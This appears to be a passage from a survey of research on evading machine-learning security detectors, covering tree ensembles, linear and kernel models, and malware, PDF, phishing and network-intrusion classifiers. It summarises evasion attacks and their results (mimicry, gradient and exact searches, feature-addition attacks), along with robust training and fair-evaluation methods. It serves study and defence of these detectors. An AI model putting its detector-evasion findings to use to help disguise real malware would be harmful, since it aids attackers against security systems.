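A likely reason is that one small change to the input can alter the output of many trees. Suppose 60 of the 200 trees in a boosted ensemble test whether a feature is above 0.50, and a malicious input has the value 0.52. If each of those trees adds 0.05 less to the score when the feature is below the threshold, lowering the feature by just over 0.02 lowers the score by 3. A linear model would need a weight of about 150 on that feature for the same change to lower its score as much.

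Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it chooses the threshold that best separates the training examples, even if some lie right beside it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six training examples and a single feature. The best ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push two of them across it, which reduces accuracy to 67%. Another threshold misclassifies one example even without an attack, but no attack within the same limits can move any example across it, so accuracy stays at 83%.

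Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, suspected that some parts of an ensemble are far more sensitive than others. They generated 10,000 evading inputs for digit images and for web spam, and counted how often each feature changed. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evading inputs. They then restricted the search to the features that changed most often, and searched all features only if that failed. In tests with two search methods, such shortcuts made attacks 7.7 times faster on average. These results fit their explanation, although attacks might also reuse features because those features carry the most information about the class.

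Gerlach and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of trees in a random forest and the L-infinity change needed to evade it. On their larger or more complex datasets, forests with deeper trees tended to be easier to evade. This is plausible because deeper trees have more thresholds, so an input is more likely to lie close to one.

Tiny changes to pixel values cannot fully explain why the trees ranked last, because they also ranked last under L0, where a changed pixel may take any value. Under L0, it matters more that many trees depend on the same few pixels. Drebin's features are either present or absent, so they cannot change by a tiny amount, and the digit results therefore do not predict how random forests perform on Drebin.

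### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden boosted trees by training them on inputs altered to evade them. Before adding each new tree, they used the greedy search to alter up to 28 pixels in every training image so that the current model misclassified it as badly as possible. They chose 28 because it is the length of the image's diagonal and too few pixels to turn a two into a six. They added the altered images to the originals with the correct labels, trained the next tree on both, then generated a new set against the enlarged model. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images, though never on more than 24,000 images at a time.

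The hardened model needed deeper trees, with up to six tests in a row instead of four, but it misclassified only 0.20% of the test images. Under L0, it appeared even harder to evade than the RBF-SVM. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, however, it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees.

The hardened model's losses under the other three measures are more certain than its gain under L0. The exact search had not finished on this model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest changes it found within an hour. These are upper bounds, so the true L0 minimum may be lower than reported. Under the other three measures, the changes found were already smaller than the exact minima for the original model, and a longer search could only have widened the gap.

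They do not explain the side effect. In the linear example with one strong and 99 weak features, spreading the weights helped the L-infinity attacker. The same effect could explain the loss under L-infinity, but not the loss under L1.

### Training against the attacker's real costs

Chen and colleagues designed a training algorithm that accounts for evasion when choosing each threshold. For every candidate threshold, the algorithm identifies the training examples that an attacker could push across it and assigns each one to whichever side makes the split worse. It then selects the threshold that still gives the best split. Trying every assignment would take too long, so the algorithm places the examples one by one.

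The first test of the method used the same limit for every feature. For telling twos from sixes, the average L-infinity change needed to evade boosted trees rose from 0.06 to 0.33 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.6%. For random forests, the change needed rose from 0.04 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy. These figures come from the exact search, so they are not inflated by a weak attack.

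Equal limits are unrealistic for security data, where some features are much harder to change than others and the direction of the change matters. Chen and colleagues therefore let the user set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature. They tested this on links that spammers post on Twitter, using 25 features describing the accounts and the chains of redirects behind the links. A spammer can easily add hashtags to a post, but can't easily shorten the geographical distance a redirect chain spans, because they have little control over where the available machines are.

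The four cost levels were negligible, low, medium and high. The limits in the table are the largest changes the training allowed at each level, as a share of the feature's range. The last column gives the average evasion cost found by the exact search, when changes to negligible-, low- and medium-cost features cost 1, 2 and 4 per unit and high-cost features cannot change.

| Training | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Evasion cost |
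|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Earlier robust method, 3% for every feature | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Cost-aware, 8/4/2/0% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, 12/6/3/0% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, 32/16/8/0% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

The fourth model had the highest evasion cost, 10.6 times that of ordinary training. The third seems like a better choice, since it reached 9.9 times with half as many false alarms. Training against a stronger attacker did not always help, and the last model was less accurate and much easier to evade than the two before it. Unlike adversarial boosting, the cost-aware method also made the best models harder to evade under L1 and L2, though it trained for neither.

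Part of the improvement may have come from tolerating more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the models at a fixed false alarm rate. The robust models also had 150 trees of up to 24 levels, while the ordinary model had 30 trees of up to eight. The comparison with the earlier robust method is fairer because that method used trees of the same size and number. Both smaller sets of cost-aware limits produced a higher evasion cost and fewer false alarms than that method, which supports fitting the training to the attacker's costs.

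Robust training can greatly improve accuracy under attack, even when the attacker can make only tiny changes. In tests by Gerlach and colleagues, an ordinary random forest classified 77% of transactions correctly on a fraud dataset, but only 10% when an attacker could change each feature by up to 0.00015. A forest trained with GROOT, which also chooses thresholds for their worst case, scored 77% without the attack and 76% with it. On a census dataset, the ordinary forest lost only about one percentage point under the change they tested. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can look robust by predicting the most common class most of the time, so accuracy under attack can be misleading without a separate error rate for each class.

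### Two black-box attacks, two verdicts

An outside attacker usually doesn't know the trees, and many evaluations take this attacker's position. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed how much the verdict can then depend on the choice of attack. They trained random forests and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on four security datasets and attacked them in three ways:

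- **ZOO** estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and comparing the scores.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help.
- **HopSkipJump** sees only labels and searches along the boundary between the classes.

The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over attack limits from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

| Dataset | Model | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
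|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | Random forest | 92% | 79% | 81% |
| Phishing links | XGBoost | 98% | 36% | 65% |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | Random forest | 81% | 18% | 84% |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | XGBoost | 89% | 30% | 81% |
| Device traffic (NF-ToN-IoT) | Random forest | 68% | 48% | 52% |
| Device traffic (NF-ToN-IoT) | XGBoost | 97% | 46% | 52% |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | Random forest | 65% | 49% | 62% |
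| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | XGBoost | 100% | 44% | 89% |

XGBoost's accuracy on the phishing data was 98% both with and without ZOO, so the attack had almost no effect. The small input changes ZOO uses to estimate gradients rarely crossed a split threshold in the trees, so its estimates were usually zero. Running ten times as many steps did not help. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, defeated the same model with 150 queries per attempt. ZOO made XGBoost appear more robust than the random forest on all four datasets, but Square Attack reversed the order on three of them.

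These results are better evidence about the models than about real attacks, because the altered records did not have to be valid. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as having only two or three possible values. Switching such a feature to another value changes it by at least one standard deviation, more than three times the largest change they allowed, so the model was fooled by fractional values that a real phishing page could not have.

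Retraining on inputs altered by Square Attack raised XGBoost's average accuracy under that attack from 37% to 76% on the phishing data, and barely reduced its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The random forest's average accuracy under the same attack fell from 77% to 72%. Because Square Attack generated both the training and test examples, some of XGBoost's gain may not carry over to other attacks. On UNSW-NB15, however, XGBoost improved modestly under all three attacks.

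### Recent ensemble defences

Some current defences still rely on the fact that gradients computed on trees are largely uninformative. Partly for this reason, *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) proposes adding XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, to a mixed group of intrusion detectors. This may stop an attacker who relies on gradients, but Square Attack defeated XGBoost without using them.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combines several LightGBM models trained on adversarial examples. This ensemble was the most robust defence in the comparison, but the attacks were built against other models and then transferred to it. An attack aimed directly at the ensemble could be much stronger.

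Another approach is to make the ensemble unpredictable. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) trains ten classifiers on different subsets of the features, adds noise to their training data and uses a random third of them for each query. A black-box attack that always evaded a single support vector machine succeeded only 32% of the time against this ensemble. With a fixed selection of classifiers, the success rate was still only 36%, so most of the protection did not come from the randomness. The test used 600 artificial examples with ten features, and an attacker could average out much of the randomness by repeating each query.

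An exact search avoids such doubts about the strength of the attack, and it does not always show that trees are vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used one to confirm that ordinary tree ensembles were robust on network flows, under the limits the paper set on the attacker.

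## Malware detector comparisons and the problem of weak attacks

Few comparisons of malware detectors use an exact search. Most run an attack of unknown quality against several models and rank the models by how much altered malware they still catch. The advice to replace Drebin's linear classifier with a non-linear one comes from an experiment of this kind by Abaid and colleagues.

### Drebin rebuilt with four classifiers

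Abaid and colleagues trained a linear SVM, a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network on Drebin's features, using 70% of the Drebin data. They then tried to disguise the 1,010 malicious apps in the remaining 30% that their copy of Drebin, the linear SVM, had detected. The linear SVM's detection rate therefore starts at 100%.

Every attacker in the study trains a replica of the detector and uses it to rank the features, then removes the app's features most indicative of malware and adds those most typical of harmless apps. In the main comparison, the attacker can add any feature but remove only calls, component names and network addresses, because an app has to declare its permissions and hardware.

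The study's eight attackers make up for what they don't know in different ways. Those without the training data use 3,862 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,788 malicious ones. Those who don't know the features guess that the detector looks at permissions and calls, and those who don't know the algorithm pick another, such as logistic regression instead of the linear SVM. The table gives the lowest detection rates for the linear SVM.

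| Attacker's knowledge | Number of attackers | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with or without the rest | 4 | 0% |
| Feature set but not the training data | 2 | 0% |
| Algorithm only, or nothing | 2 | 12% |

The fully informed attacker needed fewer than 25 changes to reach 0%. That figure may understate the number of altered features, because the study counts removing n features and adding n others as n changes. Much of the attack's effect came from adding features. An attacker who knew only the training data and could only remove features got no lower than 55%.

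The attacker labelled as having no knowledge also had some relevant information. The 1,788 malicious apps came from Drebin's own collection, although Abaid and colleagues kept them out of the detector's training set. The attacker's features also overlapped with Drebin's, which include permissions and calls. They acknowledge this, explaining that Drebin extracts so many kinds of features that they could not find a set with no overlap.

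The random forest was much harder to evade. Attackers who did not know the feature set barely affected it, and the attacker with no knowledge never pushed its detection rate below 78%. The same attacker lowered the neural network's detection rate to 23%, much closer to the linear SVM's 12%. Abaid and colleagues conclude that non-linear classifiers were more resilient in their experiments, but add that this may not hold in other settings.

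### One recipe for every model

Comparing models under the same attack can be unfair because the attack suits some models better than others. Changing features in order of weight is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, but it can waste many changes on a model in which features depend on each other.

The earlier rule flags an app that has both A and B or both C and D. If a ranking puts the features in the order A, B, C, D, an attacker who follows it with an app that has all four removes A, which breaks the first pair, then removes B, which has no further effect, and evades the rule only after removing C. Removing just A and C would have been enough. With ten such pairs, following the ranking takes 19 removals instead of ten, so the rule looks almost twice as robust as it is.

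A random forest has no weights to rank. The usual substitute is an importance score, which measures how much a feature helps the trees separate the training examples. The standard score in scikit-learn, the software library Abaid and colleagues used to build their forest, gives a feature the same score for every app and doesn't show whether the feature points towards malware or away from it. An attacker who relied on it could easily end up removing features that make an app look harmless.

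Abaid and colleagues attacked the neural network only with feature rankings from other models, because its parameters do not translate into one weight per feature. But the network's gradient gives a weight for each feature at any given input, and Biggio and colleagues had published the formula for neural networks in 2013. The 23% therefore comes from an attack based on other models' rankings, and one that used the network's own gradients might have done more damage.

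Two results in the study would be impossible with a well-designed attack. More freedom or knowledge should never make evasion harder, because an attacker can always ignore it. First, detection rates sometimes rose again as the number of changes grew. Abaid and colleagues explain that some apps have only a few features with positive weights. Once those are gone, the attack procedure removes features with negative weights, which makes the app look more malicious. An attacker following the score would have stopped. Second, in attacks on the neural network with substitute training data, attackers who knew nothing did better than those who knew the feature set. Both results come from the attack procedure, so the measured detection rates are only upper limits on what the models would catch under a good attack.

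### A forest that caught little malware

The forest's 78% should also be compared with a baseline. Trained on the full Drebin data, the random forest caught only 4% of malware. Its accuracy was 95.7%, the same as a program that labelled every app harmless would score, because harmless apps make up 95.7% of the data. Training on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps raised the forest's detection rate to 50%. A single decision tree was only 51% accurate on the full data, far below the score from labelling every app harmless, which suggests that the tree models were poorly tuned.

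A forest that catches half of all malware at best cannot catch 78% of it after an attack. The 78% presumably refers to apps that the forest detected before the attack. On that reading, the results of the attack with no knowledge can be converted into shares of all malware:

| Detector | Caught before the attack | Still caught after it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92% | 12% of 92% = 11% |
| Random forest, balanced training | 50% | 78% of 50% = 39% |
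| Random forest, full training data | 4% | 78% of 4% = 3% |

The balanced forest still detects more malware than the linear SVM under attack, but it misses half of the unmodified malware. The table also omits false alarm rates, which Abaid and colleagues did not hold equal across classifiers. Balanced training makes a model more likely to label an app malicious, so part of the forest's advantage may come from flagging more apps overall, including benign ones.

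The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that attacks designed for linear models transfer poorly to forests. Rankings from a random forest were also much less effective against the linear SVM than rankings from logistic regression. When the attacker had the training data and the feature set, rankings from AdaBoost, another method that combines many simple classifiers, worked as well against the forest as rankings from a forest. Switching to a forest may therefore stop attackers who reuse a tool built for linear models, at least until someone writes one for forests.

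### The PDF detector that seemed immune

The same problem had already caused a dispute over malicious PDF files. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, described a detector whose features are paths through a file's structure of nested objects. In laboratory tests, an RBF-SVM caught 99.9% of malicious files and raised a false alarm on about one harmless file in 9,000.

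Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector, assuming that the attacker knew the model but could only add content. A decision tree was trivial to evade. A linear SVM took moderate effort, and the attacker could evade it by adding the features with the most negative weights. That method failed against the RBF-SVM, so they tried mimicry, making a malicious file look like a harmless one. They trained new models on 10,000 files, picked the harmless file that the model classified most confidently, and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files.

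The linear SVM's accuracy fell to about 50%. The RBF-SVM missed 28 of the 5,000 files before the attack and 30 after it. The paper reports this increase as 0.025%, and others have quoted that figure, but two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. Šrndić and Laskov called the RBF-SVM "almost immune" to sophisticated attacks. They admitted they had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the classifier's non-linear transformation was too hard to invert.

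This attack also suits linear models. Each copied feature changes a linear model's score by its own weight, regardless of what else the file contains, so copying a very harmless-looking file lowers the score of almost any malicious one. In an RBF-SVM, copied features help only if they make the whole file resemble harmless examples, and the malicious features are still there. The attack also used only one destination for all 5,000 files, although the best one may differ from file to file.

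A trial on newly submitted files had already suggested that the RBF-SVM was vulnerable to evasion. In one week, it missed 1,842 malicious files that all had the same 99 paths, but caught 2,595 others that had those 99 paths and 11 more. Removing the 11 extra paths would therefore have let all 2,595 files evade detection, if the attacker could remove them without breaking the files. The mimicry test could not reveal this weakness because it only added features.

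### The reversal

Šrndić and Laskov also worked with Biggio and colleagues on the gradient attack published the same year. That attack can optionally pull a malicious file towards harmless examples. It uses the 50 harmless files nearest to the malicious file's current version, so each malicious file has its own target, which can change during the attack.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split them at random into training and test sets five times, and let the attack add up to 50 keywords. The RBF-SVM was harder to evade than the linear SVM, but the attack still evaded it with high probability. This result undermined the general claim about RBF-SVMs, although the experiment did not test the detector that had prompted the claim. That detector recorded structural paths, while the ones in the experiment counted about 100 keywords.

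Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, attacked structural detectors with "reverse mimicry", which hides malicious content in a harmless file so that most of the structure is harmless from the outset. They found that it easily defeated these detectors. An attacker who instead starts from a malicious file and adds features to it may never reach the same result.

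A year later, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov evaded PDFrate, a non-linear detector in use on a public website. PDFrate scored each PDF file by the share of trees in a 1,000-tree random forest that voted malicious. The attackers knew 135 of its 202 features and could influence 68, about half of which they could only increase. They altered 100 malicious files from the forest's training data, 97 of which had scored 100%, and confirmed with another analysis tool that the altered files were still malicious.

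The attackers used two methods. The first was again mimicry, but they modified each malicious file to imitate each of 30 harmless files, used a local model to choose the most promising result, and submitted only that one to PDFrate. The second was the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues. Because a random forest has no useful gradient, they ran this attack against an RBF-SVM they had trained themselves.

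Mimicry reduced the median PDFrate score to between 28% and 42%, depending on what the attacker knew, and the gradient attack reduced it to between 29% and 34%. With a cutoff of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in five of the six tests. The gradient attack did even better against the RBF-SVM it was designed for, pushing every file far across the boundary. Šrndić and Laskov, who had called this type of classifier almost immune, thought the attack would very likely have achieved perfect evasion if PDFrate had used that model.

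The two studies do not isolate the effect of a better attack, because the 2014 attackers could lower some features as well as raise others, and the detectors used different features. But the 2013 detector's successor, Hidost, also proved vulnerable. Hidost, which Šrndić's doctoral thesis describes, generalises the earlier detector's structural features. In 2016, an automated search edited malicious files at random and kept promising variants. For all 500 files it tried, it found working versions that evaded Hidost, and it did the same for PDFrate.

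Biggio and Roli conclude that a system's resistance to an attack aimed at something else is little evidence that it would resist a stronger one, and that researchers should test all systems under the same worst-case assumptions. This applies to defences too, such as the proposal by PDFrate's designers to add malicious files with altered features to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against the attack the designers had in mind, but found that their own mimicry attack reduced the retrained model's accuracy to below 10%. The designers' attack had also changed lists of features directly. When Šrndić and Laskov carried it out on real files, it had little effect, because changing one feature altered others.

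### When a stronger attack does worse

Weak attacks can also make linear models look more robust than they are. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models Under Poisoning, Evasion, and Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest on handwritten digits under two attacks. The first is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The second takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Against the forest, both attacks use the gradient of a separate logistic regression. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

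| Limit per pixel | SVM, one step | SVM, several steps | Logistic, one step | Logistic, several steps | Forest, one step | Forest, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 67.4 | 59.7 |
| 0.02 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 31.9 | 41.6 | 42.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

An attack that takes several steps should do at least as much damage as one that takes a single step. This held for logistic regression, but the linear SVM kept up to four percentage points more accuracy under the multi-step attack than under the single-step one. The difference is small, and with only three runs per model, the confidence intervals overlap at every limit except the lowest. In its discussion, *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* makes the gap look much larger by comparing 78.0% with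 54.3%, which were measured at different limits.

The paper attributes the effect to the SVM's training loss, whose gradient can vanish, and suggests that the attack stalls after an image has crossed the boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, since an image on the wrong side of the boundary is already misclassified. Attacking a plain linear SVM also doesn't require a gradient search. For each of the other nine digits, an attacker can apply the formula for the smallest successful change to the difference between the true digit's score and that digit's score, then choose the smallest of the nine results.

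The borrowed attack on the forest gives mixed results. On digits, at the lowest limit, it did more damage to the forest than the direct attacks did to either linear model, although the forest was the most accurate of the three without an attack. This fits the exact results of Kantchelian and colleagues, who found forests easier to evade than linear models on a similar task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the same method only lowered the forest's accuracy from 41.1% to 40.3% at a limit of 0.01, while both linear models fell below 1%. The attack may have changed the images in the wrong direction, so the CIFAR-10 result alone doesn't show that forests are more robust.

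Rajhans and Khawarev found a similar anomaly in a neural network they tested on phishing links. Its average accuracy was 61.0% under a one-step attack and 72.5% under a ten-step attack. They traced this to the step size. This is plausible because each step moved a feature by 0.01, so ten steps could move it by at most 0.1, a third of the largest change allowed (0.3).

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests classifiers that approximate a kernel machine with random features to run faster. Its attacks include one that follows exact gradients and another, SPSA, that estimates the slope from scores at random nearby points. Exact gradients did more damage, as expected, to models based on the Gaussian kernel, which the RBF-SVM uses. Models based on the Laplacian kernel, which Russu recommends, showed significant gradient masking, meaning that their gradients did not reveal changes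 that would have worked, so accuracy under a gradient attack overstated their robustness.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs an adaptive attack for each model, so the models will usually face different attacks. For a linear classifier, the cost formula or a sorted list of weights is enough. Tree ensembles need an exact search or a search over leaves, while kernel machines and neural networks need gradients and a method that works where the gradients fail. Researchers can also check that the attack never does worse with a larger limit, more knowledge or more steps. Failing any of these checks shows that a better attack is available, though an attack can pass them all and still be weak.

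The models also need equal false alarm rates and similar detection rates before the attack, because the threshold alone can make a model look more robust. In the FakeInstaller example, lowering it from 2 to 1 forces the attacker to remove four features instead of two, even though the weights are the same.

Biggio and colleagues gave every detector the same false alarm rate. When detection rates still differ, it is easiest to compare the changes needed to evade each model on samples that all the models catch, as Kantchelian and colleagues did with their digits. This comparison leaves out malware that any model misses before the attack, so studies should also report the share of all malware that each model catches under attack.

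Attackers must also be allowed the same changes, at the same costs, against every model. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) did this for logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. All four separated phishing sites from legitimate ones well, and all four had a median evasion cost of 2, including on a set of 300 sites common to all the models. Successful attacks concentrated on a few low-cost features with a large effect on the score. If a couple of low-cost changes remove the evidence that every model relies on, the choice between a linear and a non-linear model makes little difference to the typical evasion cost.

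Android researchers can now run such comparisons on a larger scale. *More Is Never Less* (2026) notes that linear, tree-based and neural detectors can all use the same list of Drebin features, and that attacks on real apps exist for this representation. Its dataset contains 224,965 Google Play apps spanning four years, with upload dates, so researchers can train on older apps and test on newer ones. The competition that DeepTrust won used a standard protocol called ELSA-RAMD. According to Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, all entrants had to use Drebin's features or a subset of them, and the benchmark has one track for attacks on feature lists and another for attacks that modify the apps themselves. A shared protocol gives every detector the same data and permitted changes, but someone still has to design an attack for each detector.

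## Which features the attacker can change

Detectors often use features that the attacker cannot change. Someone attacking a server decides what to send to it, but not how many bytes it sends back. In a linear model, a fixed feature contributes the same amount to the score whatever the attacker does, so the cost formula should include only the weights of the features the attacker can change:

evasion cost = |f(x)| / (dual norm of the changeable features' weights)

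The earlier input that scored 12, with weights of 4 and 3, had an evasion cost of 3 under L1, 2.4 under L2 and 1.71 under L-infinity. If the first feature is fixed, the attacker must lower the second by 4, so the cost rises to 4 under all three measures. If the second feature also cannot fall by more than 3, the score cannot drop below 3 and evasion is impossible. The same can happen with a non-linear model that relies mainly on fixed features. A comparison of model families therefore depends on which changes the researchers allow, and on how much each model happens to use features the attacker cannot change.

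### Trees that withstood an exact search

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Abdulhamid Zaro compared four network intrusion detectors: a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network and a small transformer. They classify flows, each a numerical summary of an exchange of packets between two computers. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless flows. The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of traffic recorded over five days, and after cleaning contained 1.7 million flows with 82 features each.

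The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. These describe the number, size and timing of the packets that the attacker's computer sends, along with the flow's duration and some overall totals and rates. The other 40 features stayed fixed, including those that describe the server's responses, the protocol and the TCP flags, which are packet markers used to open, acknowledge or close a connection.

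Zaro took the logarithm of each feature, divided it by the feature's standard deviation, and limited how far the attacker could move any feature on that scale. At a limit of 0.2, the attacker could roughly double or halve a typical feature. At 0.5, which Zaro considers a stress test and not a realistic attack, the attacker could multiply or divide it by about five. For the tree ensembles, an exact search either found an evading flow within the limit or proved that there was none. For the networks, Zaro used several approximate attacks, and the table shows their lowest detection rate under any of these attacks.

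| Detector | No attack | Limit of 0.2 | Limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | at least 99.8% | at least 98.8% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 100.0% | at least 99.3% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | at most 90.9% | at most 18.7% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | at most 94.6% | at most 66.7% |

A gradient attack using full knowledge of the convolutional network reduced the network's detection rate to 22.0% at a limit of 0.5. A search using only the network's scores reduced it to 18.7%, but on a sample with a larger share of the rare attack types that the networks handled worst. Better attacks could only lower the networks' figures further. No attack within the limits could push the trees below their reported figures on the flows tested, so a weak attack on the trees does not explain the gap between trees and networks.

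All the figures are better because the data were split at random, which can put flows from one attack session in both the training and test sets. Zaro also trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested them on the rest. At a limit of 0.2, the lowest detection rates were 98.5% for the random forest, 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the convolutional network. Zaro did not include the exact search in this check.

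Zaro had not expected the trees to be so hard to evade. In Kantchelian and colleagues' experiments with digits, by contrast, tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade, but the attacker could change every pixel. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' tests use the server's responses and the TCP flags, which the attacker could not change, but did not verify this. Repeating the exact search with all 82 features open to change could check this explanation. If it is right, far fewer flows should remain certified.

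The study did not test a linear model, so it cannot show whether trees resist evasion better than linear classifiers under these limits. A linear classifier with most of its weight on the server's responses might have done just as well.

### Disagreement over what is controllable

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) and *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) both divide features into those the attacker can set directly, those the attacker can influence through sustained behaviour, and those the attacker cannot control. Both papers put TCP flags among the features an attacker can set directly, and the first paper also includes the window size, which limits how much data the other computer can send at once. Zaro, by contrast, kept flags and initial window sizes fixed.

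Zaro's attacker is too strong in one respect, because some of the 42 features it can change, such as bytes per second, depend partly on the server. Zaro points out that preventing the attacker from changing these features could only raise the detection rates. Letting the attacker change the flags could lower the rates, and the proposed explanation for the trees' robustness relies partly on those flags.

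Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. On traffic from internet-connected devices, a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27% when the attacker could change features by up to 0.01 standard deviations, while a convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy. The altered flows had been designed to fool the convolutional network, so an attack aimed at the forest could have lowered its accuracy further.

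Raj and colleagues blame the sharp thresholds in decision trees, but their choice of features may also have contributed. Their 30 features include the flow's identifier, source port and timestamp, all of which Zaro discarded because they can reveal the label. A forest can learn when each attack was recorded, and a tiny shift in the timestamp may then make it misclassify the flow. The two studies use different datasets, features and attacks, so neither ranking applies to intrusion detection in general.

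### Flows with inconsistent arithmetic

Some flow features are calculated from others. Bytes per second, for example, must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such identities, all of which held for every unaltered test flow. After the attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of flows violated each identity that involved a changed feature, so real traffic could not have produced those flows.

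Zaro then repeated most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. At limits up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate stayed at 99.8% for both tree ensembles, rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network, and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the transformer. At 0.5, the score-based search was almost equally effective with and without the recalculation, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

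In Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, repairing the records often undid the evasion. One likely reason is that they made repairs only after the attack had finished, whereas Zaro's attacks could take the recalculated features into account while running. An identity such as the one for bytes per second also lets the attacker choose the total bytes and the duration.

The exact search did not enforce the eight identities, but its guarantee still holds for flows that satisfy them, because it covered all such flows within the limits. As Zaro acknowledges, a flow that satisfies all eight may still not correspond to any possible sequence of packets. An attack on real traffic would therefore be a stronger test of the networks.

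### Unfamiliar attacks

Zaro originally planned to use altered flows as substitutes for new kinds of attack. To check whether the altered flows were realistic, Zaro retrained each detector without one of six attack families, such as port scans or password guessing, and tested it on the missing family. On average, the random forest caught 76% of the unfamiliar attack flows, XGBoost 40%, the convolutional network 26% and the transformer 23%.

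The two tree ensembles were almost equally robust to altered flows, but the forest caught nearly twice as many unfamiliar attacks. Both ensembles did better than both networks on robustness and on detecting unfamiliar attacks, but robustness did not predict which ensemble or which network would detect more unfamiliar attacks. On a second dataset, XGBoost kept a 99.1% detection rate at alteration limits up to 0.2 and caught 71% of unfamiliar attacks.

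Evasion cost measures how much an attacker must modify an attack the detector has already learned in order to avoid detection. A high evasion cost offers little protection against an attacker who can switch to a different kind of attack, because that attacker does not have to stay close to the learned ones.

### Scores that never fall

Restrictions on the direction of a change can protect a detector even if its size is unlimited. Malware authors can easily add content to a program, but removing something may break it. A monotone classifier takes advantage of this. Its malicious score g never falls when a feature is added or increased:

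if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, then g(x′) ≥ g(x)

An attacker who can only add features can never evade such a classifier, however many they add.

A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights is negative. If the attacker only adds features, the score changes by w·(x′ − x), a sum of products that are all zero or positive. In the FakeInstaller example, a monotone classifier could not give a feature a weight of −1.6, so the attacker would have to remove two features instead of adding one.

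A decision tree is monotone if raising a feature never leads to a leaf with a lower value, and a sum of monotone trees is also monotone. XGBoost can enforce this during training by setting bounds at each split. For example, if a split separates inputs into a low side worth 0.2 and a high side worth 0.6, a bound of 0.4 could keep all later leaves on the low side from exceeding 0.4 and all later leaves on the high side from falling below it.

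The guarantee does not depend on whether a model is linear. The rule that requires all five FakeInstaller features is monotone, so an attacker can never evade it by adding features. Adding any one missing feature flips the parity rule's label, so that rule is not monotone.

### The loss of harmless evidence

A monotone detector cannot use a feature as evidence that a program is harmless, so it has less information. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) measured the resulting loss in performance for logistic regression on Windows programs, represented by short sequences of bytes, and on two email collections. The attacker knew each model completely and could only add features. The last column gives the number of additions that evaded the ordinary model every time.

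| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with non-negative weights | Additions needed against the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 95.5% | 91.1% | 41 |
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% | 82.6% | 7 |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% | 93.6% | 4 |

The attacker could not evade the constrained models by adding features, no matter how many. All of these models are linear, so a linear model can be very easy or impossible to evade by adding features, depending only on the signs of its weights. Constrained training also pushed the weights of harmless features to zero, which made the models sparse. The models that were secure against this attacker were therefore also sparse, whereas Sec-SVM's even weights had required a denser model.

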